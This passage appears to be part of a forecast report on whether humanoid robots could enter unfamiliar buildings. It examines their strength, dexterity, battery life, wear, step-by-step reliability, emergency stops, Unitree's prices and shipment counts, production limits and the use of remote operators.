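The strongest robot bodies already far exceed human capabilities, according to the Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, but the cheapest do not. Unitree's R1 humanoid costs as little as $4,900 and weighs about 25 kg, according to the investor newsletter Banyan Hill (2026). If it can shift its weight by 15 cm, the balance formula used earlier for doors gives it a maximum push or pull of about 37 newtons at a height of 1 m, which is the weight of less than 4 kg. Companies that sell home robots also have a reason to keep them weak, because a machine strong enough for hard physical labour could injure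 the people around it, though someone who wanted to force a door would not have that reason.

The best robot hands match human dexterity, according to The Economist, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti points out that they lack human sensitivity. A hand that moves its fingers as well as a person does can still feel less. It might, for example, roll a key between its fingers without detecting that the key had begun to slip. People also notice small differences in temperature when they pick things up, and giving robots such senses would be a programming problem as well as an engineering one, according to the article.

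Robots don't seem to need much touch sensing to open ordinary doors. DoorMan, the network that got a humanoid through unfamiliar doors, relied on a camera and the robot's joint measurements. Poor touch sensing would matter more when a robot handles a small mechanism that its hand hides from the camera.

Durability may be a bigger problem for dexterous hands. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists the precision and durability of these hands among technologies that are still immature. This is fairly credible because Unitree sells such hands. A simple gripper costs less and has fewer parts to break, and frontier models currently control grippers better. The most human-like hand is therefore probably not the best one for entry.

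### Batteries, wear and weather

A bigger battery makes a robot heavier, so the robot uses more power. If a robot weighs m without its battery, the battery weighs b and stores energy e per kilogram, and the robot uses power p for each kilogram of total weight, it can run for

T = e b / ( p (m + b) )

Suppose a robot weighs 30 kg without its battery, uses 10 watts per kilogram of total weight, including the battery, and has batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A 3 kg battery then lasts 1.8 hours, a 6 kg battery 3.3 hours and a 12 kg battery 5.7 hours. No battery could last 20 hours, which is the energy stored per kilogram divided by the power used per kilogram. Designers must also trade capacity against charging speed and the number of charges a battery survives (*Humanoid Factors*, 2026).

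An hour or two of battery life is enough for most entries, unless the robot spends much of it waiting for a slow model. A robot that stops after every metre for a 40-second decision would cover only about 85 m in an hour. A humanoid also uses power to balance while it waits, whereas a wheeled robot uses almost none when standing still.

Heat can stop a robot before its battery runs out. ASAP is a system that uses measurements from a real robot to correct a simulation. Its developers reported overheating and damage while recording vigorous movements, according to *Physical AI* (2026). Opening a door is less strenuous, but a long pull on a heavy door also heats the motors.

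Wear is mainly a problem for robots that work every day. *Humanoid Factors* lists worn joints, fatigued cables and degraded seals among its causes. A wire that bends once every three seconds for 16 hours a day takes nearly three years to reach the 20 million bends that Reflex wants its wires to survive. In a 15-minute entry it would bend 300 times, so a wire that broke after a week in a factory would last for more than 400 entries.

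Outdoor work exposes robots to dust, water and cold. Unitree, which sells robots, claims that its joints keep out dust, survive brief immersion in water and work between −20°C and 55°C. It also says its padding and flexible parts reduce the peak force of an impact by 30–50%. A robot with sealed joints may still have an exposed hand or charging socket. Rain on the camera may be a more serious problem than rain on the motors, because poor images greatly reduced most frontier models' scores in simulation.

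### Twenty steps in a row

If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table uses 20 steps, which might include finding the handle, gripping it and releasing the latch.

| Success per step | No retries | One retry after any failure | One retry, but a fifth of failures allow none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 79% |
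| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The last two columns replace p with

p + (1 − p) r p

where r is the share of failures that the robot both detects and can retry. In the third column r is 1, and in the fourth it is 0.8. At 95% per step, a single retry after each failure does more good than raising the success rate to 99% without retries. But if a fifth of failures are final, even unlimited retries after the others would raise the 36% to only about 81%.

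A failure can be final because the robot doesn't detect it, as when a frontier model continues a lifting motion after the object has slipped out of the gripper. Better checking can fix this kind of failure. Other failures change the robot or the building so much that the robot can't try again. For example, a fall may break a joint or wedge the robot in a doorway. Some humanoids can get up after a fall, but not necessarily when they are damaged or short of space.

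An emergency stop can also make a humanoid fall. On a factory machine, the stop normally cuts the power and the machine comes to rest. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it collapse, so a safe stop depends on the balance software still working. The researchers, who work at Siemens, had a Unitree G1 move a small cube in a work area with a light barrier across the open side. Existing methods could establish the reliability of the barrier and the computer that ordered the stop, but not of the robot's response. A robot on a wide wheeled base largely avoids this problem.

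The risk of falls also distorts the published evidence. Calvert and colleagues did not repeatedly test their humanoid walking through doors, because its walking was unreliable and a fall could have damaged it beyond repair. Their 23 successes in 23 attempts therefore exclude what may be the riskiest step. They also note that DoorMan's developers reported an 83% success rate without the number of attempts, so its precision is hard to judge.

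Real steps are not independent either, because a dark porch or a worn motor can make every step harder. Suppose half of all buildings are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but without retries the robot gets into 48% of buildings instead of 36%. It gets into 82% of the easy buildings and 15% of the hard ones. Retries would also help less than the table shows, because the cause of the first failure often remains.

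### One success and daily work

A robot that completes its task 98% of the time would easily meet the yardstick's reliability standard if that rate held in unfamiliar buildings, but it might still do a job poorly. At one task every five minutes, it would attempt 96 tasks in an eight-hour day and fail at about two of them. Someone would have to notice each failure, fix the problem and restart the robot.

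*Habilis-β* (2026) measures this kind of reliability. The researchers make a robot repeat a task, typically for an hour, and count how often a person has to intervene because the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator stopped it. Repetition reveals problems that build up, such as a robot drifting slightly further out of position on each cycle. Longer trials reveal other problems, and *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to record missed connections with the charging dock, network failures and how long each recovery takes.

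Entry requires much less than daily work in most respects:

| | Staged demonstration | Reliable entry | Daily commercial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Once, after any number of failures | In the large majority of unfamiliar buildings | So often that people seldom have to step in |
| Running time | Minutes | Minutes, or longer with a slow model | Whole shifts, with charging |
| Wear | Engineers can repair the robot after each attempt | The same | Parts must last for months or years |
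| Help during the task | A person may control everything | Allowed only in the second grade | Allowed, if it costs little enough |
| Safety near people | The organisers can keep people away | Not part of the test | Employers and regulators must accept the risk |

Reliable entry with a machine the system designed has the same physical requirements, but a new design has no record of which parts break first.

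Ding and colleagues argue that immature safety certification holds back industrial humanoids more than limits on movement or handling do. That seems to overestimate how well the robots handle objects, given how often they fail at unfamiliar tasks. But to the extent the argument is right, the lack of humanoids in factories is weak evidence that the robots can't get into buildings, since people can test that without a safety certificate.

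### What a humanoid costs

One of Righetti's first humanoids cost about $1 million when it was new in the mid-2000s, and The Economist puts the price of an equivalent Chinese machine today at around $50,000. Unitree's prospectus shows the recent part of this price drop. The last column below combines average prices from the prospectus with profit margins from 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, a news report on the company's presentation to investors.

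| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Implied cost of making one (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 88% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 69% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 63% | 61,000 |

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $24,000. The 2023 figure comes from only five robots, all full-size H1s, while most later sales were probably of the smaller G1, which went on sale in 2024. The implied cost of making a humanoid fell by only about 16%, so most of the fall in price came from the shift to a cheaper product and a smaller profit on each robot. Another 72% fall in the next two years is unlikely, because at the 2025 cost Unitree would lose money on each robot.

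A robot's price hardly limits a single entry, but it affects how fast research moves. A laboratory that can replace a robot for $24,000 can risk falls that Calvert and colleagues could not. Researchers are also the main buyers. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

### How many there are

Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots companies ship. For 2025, Omdia's figure, reported in Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), is lower than IDC's (2026). Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure for that year. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own figure, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares it with two others. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump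 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's figure for the same period.

| Period | Who counted | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | About 16,000 |
| 2025 | IDC | Over 18,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| First half of 2026 | A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese companies alone |

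Part of the disagreement is about what to count. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that Unitree objects to rivals counting wheeled robots as humanoids. Counterpoint's figure for 2025 covers robots that customers had installed, and attributes 27% of them, or about 4,300, to Unitree. Unitree's prospectus reports 5,511 shipped that year, so some of the difference may be robots that customers had not yet installed.

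Whichever count is right, output has grown quickly. Counterpoint's figures imply roughly 5,600 humanoids in the first half of 2025, 10,400 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026, which fits Denain and Rivière's estimate that output doubles every six months. But Counterpoint forecasts a little over 50,000 for all of 2026, which leaves about 28,000 for the second half, so it evidently expects growth to slow. IDC forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 by 2030, well below the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider achievable if demand surges.

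Few of these robots do ordinary work. According to Counterpoint, entertainment accounted for 33.6% of shipments in the first half of 2026, data collection and research for 27%, guiding and serving the public for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. IDC attributes more than 85% of deployments in 2025 to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That is higher than Counterpoint's combined 61% for entertainment, data collection and research, partly because IDC includes guided tours.

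These numbers matter to the forecast mostly because having more robots in circulation makes it more likely that someone with a motive can get a suitable one. Four-legged robots are already more common than humanoids. Unitree alone sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025.

### What limits production

No single part currently seems to limit production. Unitree's prospectus describes the company's supply of main materials as sufficient, and its five largest suppliers provided only 23% of its purchases in 2025. The company has no fixed production capacity because it moves workers between product lines as orders change. Memory chips have become much more expensive, but the prospectus reports no shortage that delayed robot production.

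Demand looks like a tighter limit. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that companies can't move to mass production without a larger market, and a description of humanoids as "fragile in operation". State-owned companies placed many of China's orders in 2025. Unitree's spending plans suggest that it considers software the main obstacle. Although it is best known for its motors and joints, it intends to put 48% of the 4.2 billion yuan it is investing from its share sale into AI models and only 15% into a new factory.

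If demand surged, joints would be the most likely bottleneck. Each joint contains a motor, gears, sensors and electronics. A G1 has 29 joints, so making 510,000 of these robots would take nearly 15 million. Unitree makes its own joints, which keeps costs down, but it would have to expand joint production along with assembly.

Government restrictions could limit the supply of robots before factory capacity does. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* reports that the United States could bar future Unitree models from sale, and that China has responded to American measures with export curbs. Unitree also imports about a fifth of its materials. Such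 restrictions would slow American researchers and buyers but would not affect robots that people already own.

### Remote operators

Companies can sell robots before the software is good enough by paying people to take over when it fails. The Economist reports that some companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. It also suggests that remote operation alone could make some robots worth using.

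The saving depends on how often the robots need help. If each needs an operator for six minutes an hour, one person can look after five robots and be busy about half the time. When one robot gets stuck, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four also needs help (1 − 0.9⁴). If each robot needs help for half of every hour, two robots take up all of one person's time. Sharing an operator also works only when a robot can wait safely. A delivery vehicle can stop on the pavement until someone is free, but a humanoid holding a self-closing door may not be able to wait.

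An intruding robot would need a dedicated remote operator for only a few minutes, so wages would hardly matter. A skilled operator can make up for much of the recognition, planning and error-checking that the software lacks, but can't strengthen the robot's arms, feel a spring that the equipment doesn't transmit, or lift a fallen robot from a distance. Remote operation could therefore make human-assisted entry to unfamiliar buildings possible sooner, but only where the robot is physically capable of it.

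Companies could also provide useful evidence about unaided entry by publishing how often their operators intervene. A system that needed help in only one out of ten entries, with every building unfamiliar, would already meet the third grade.
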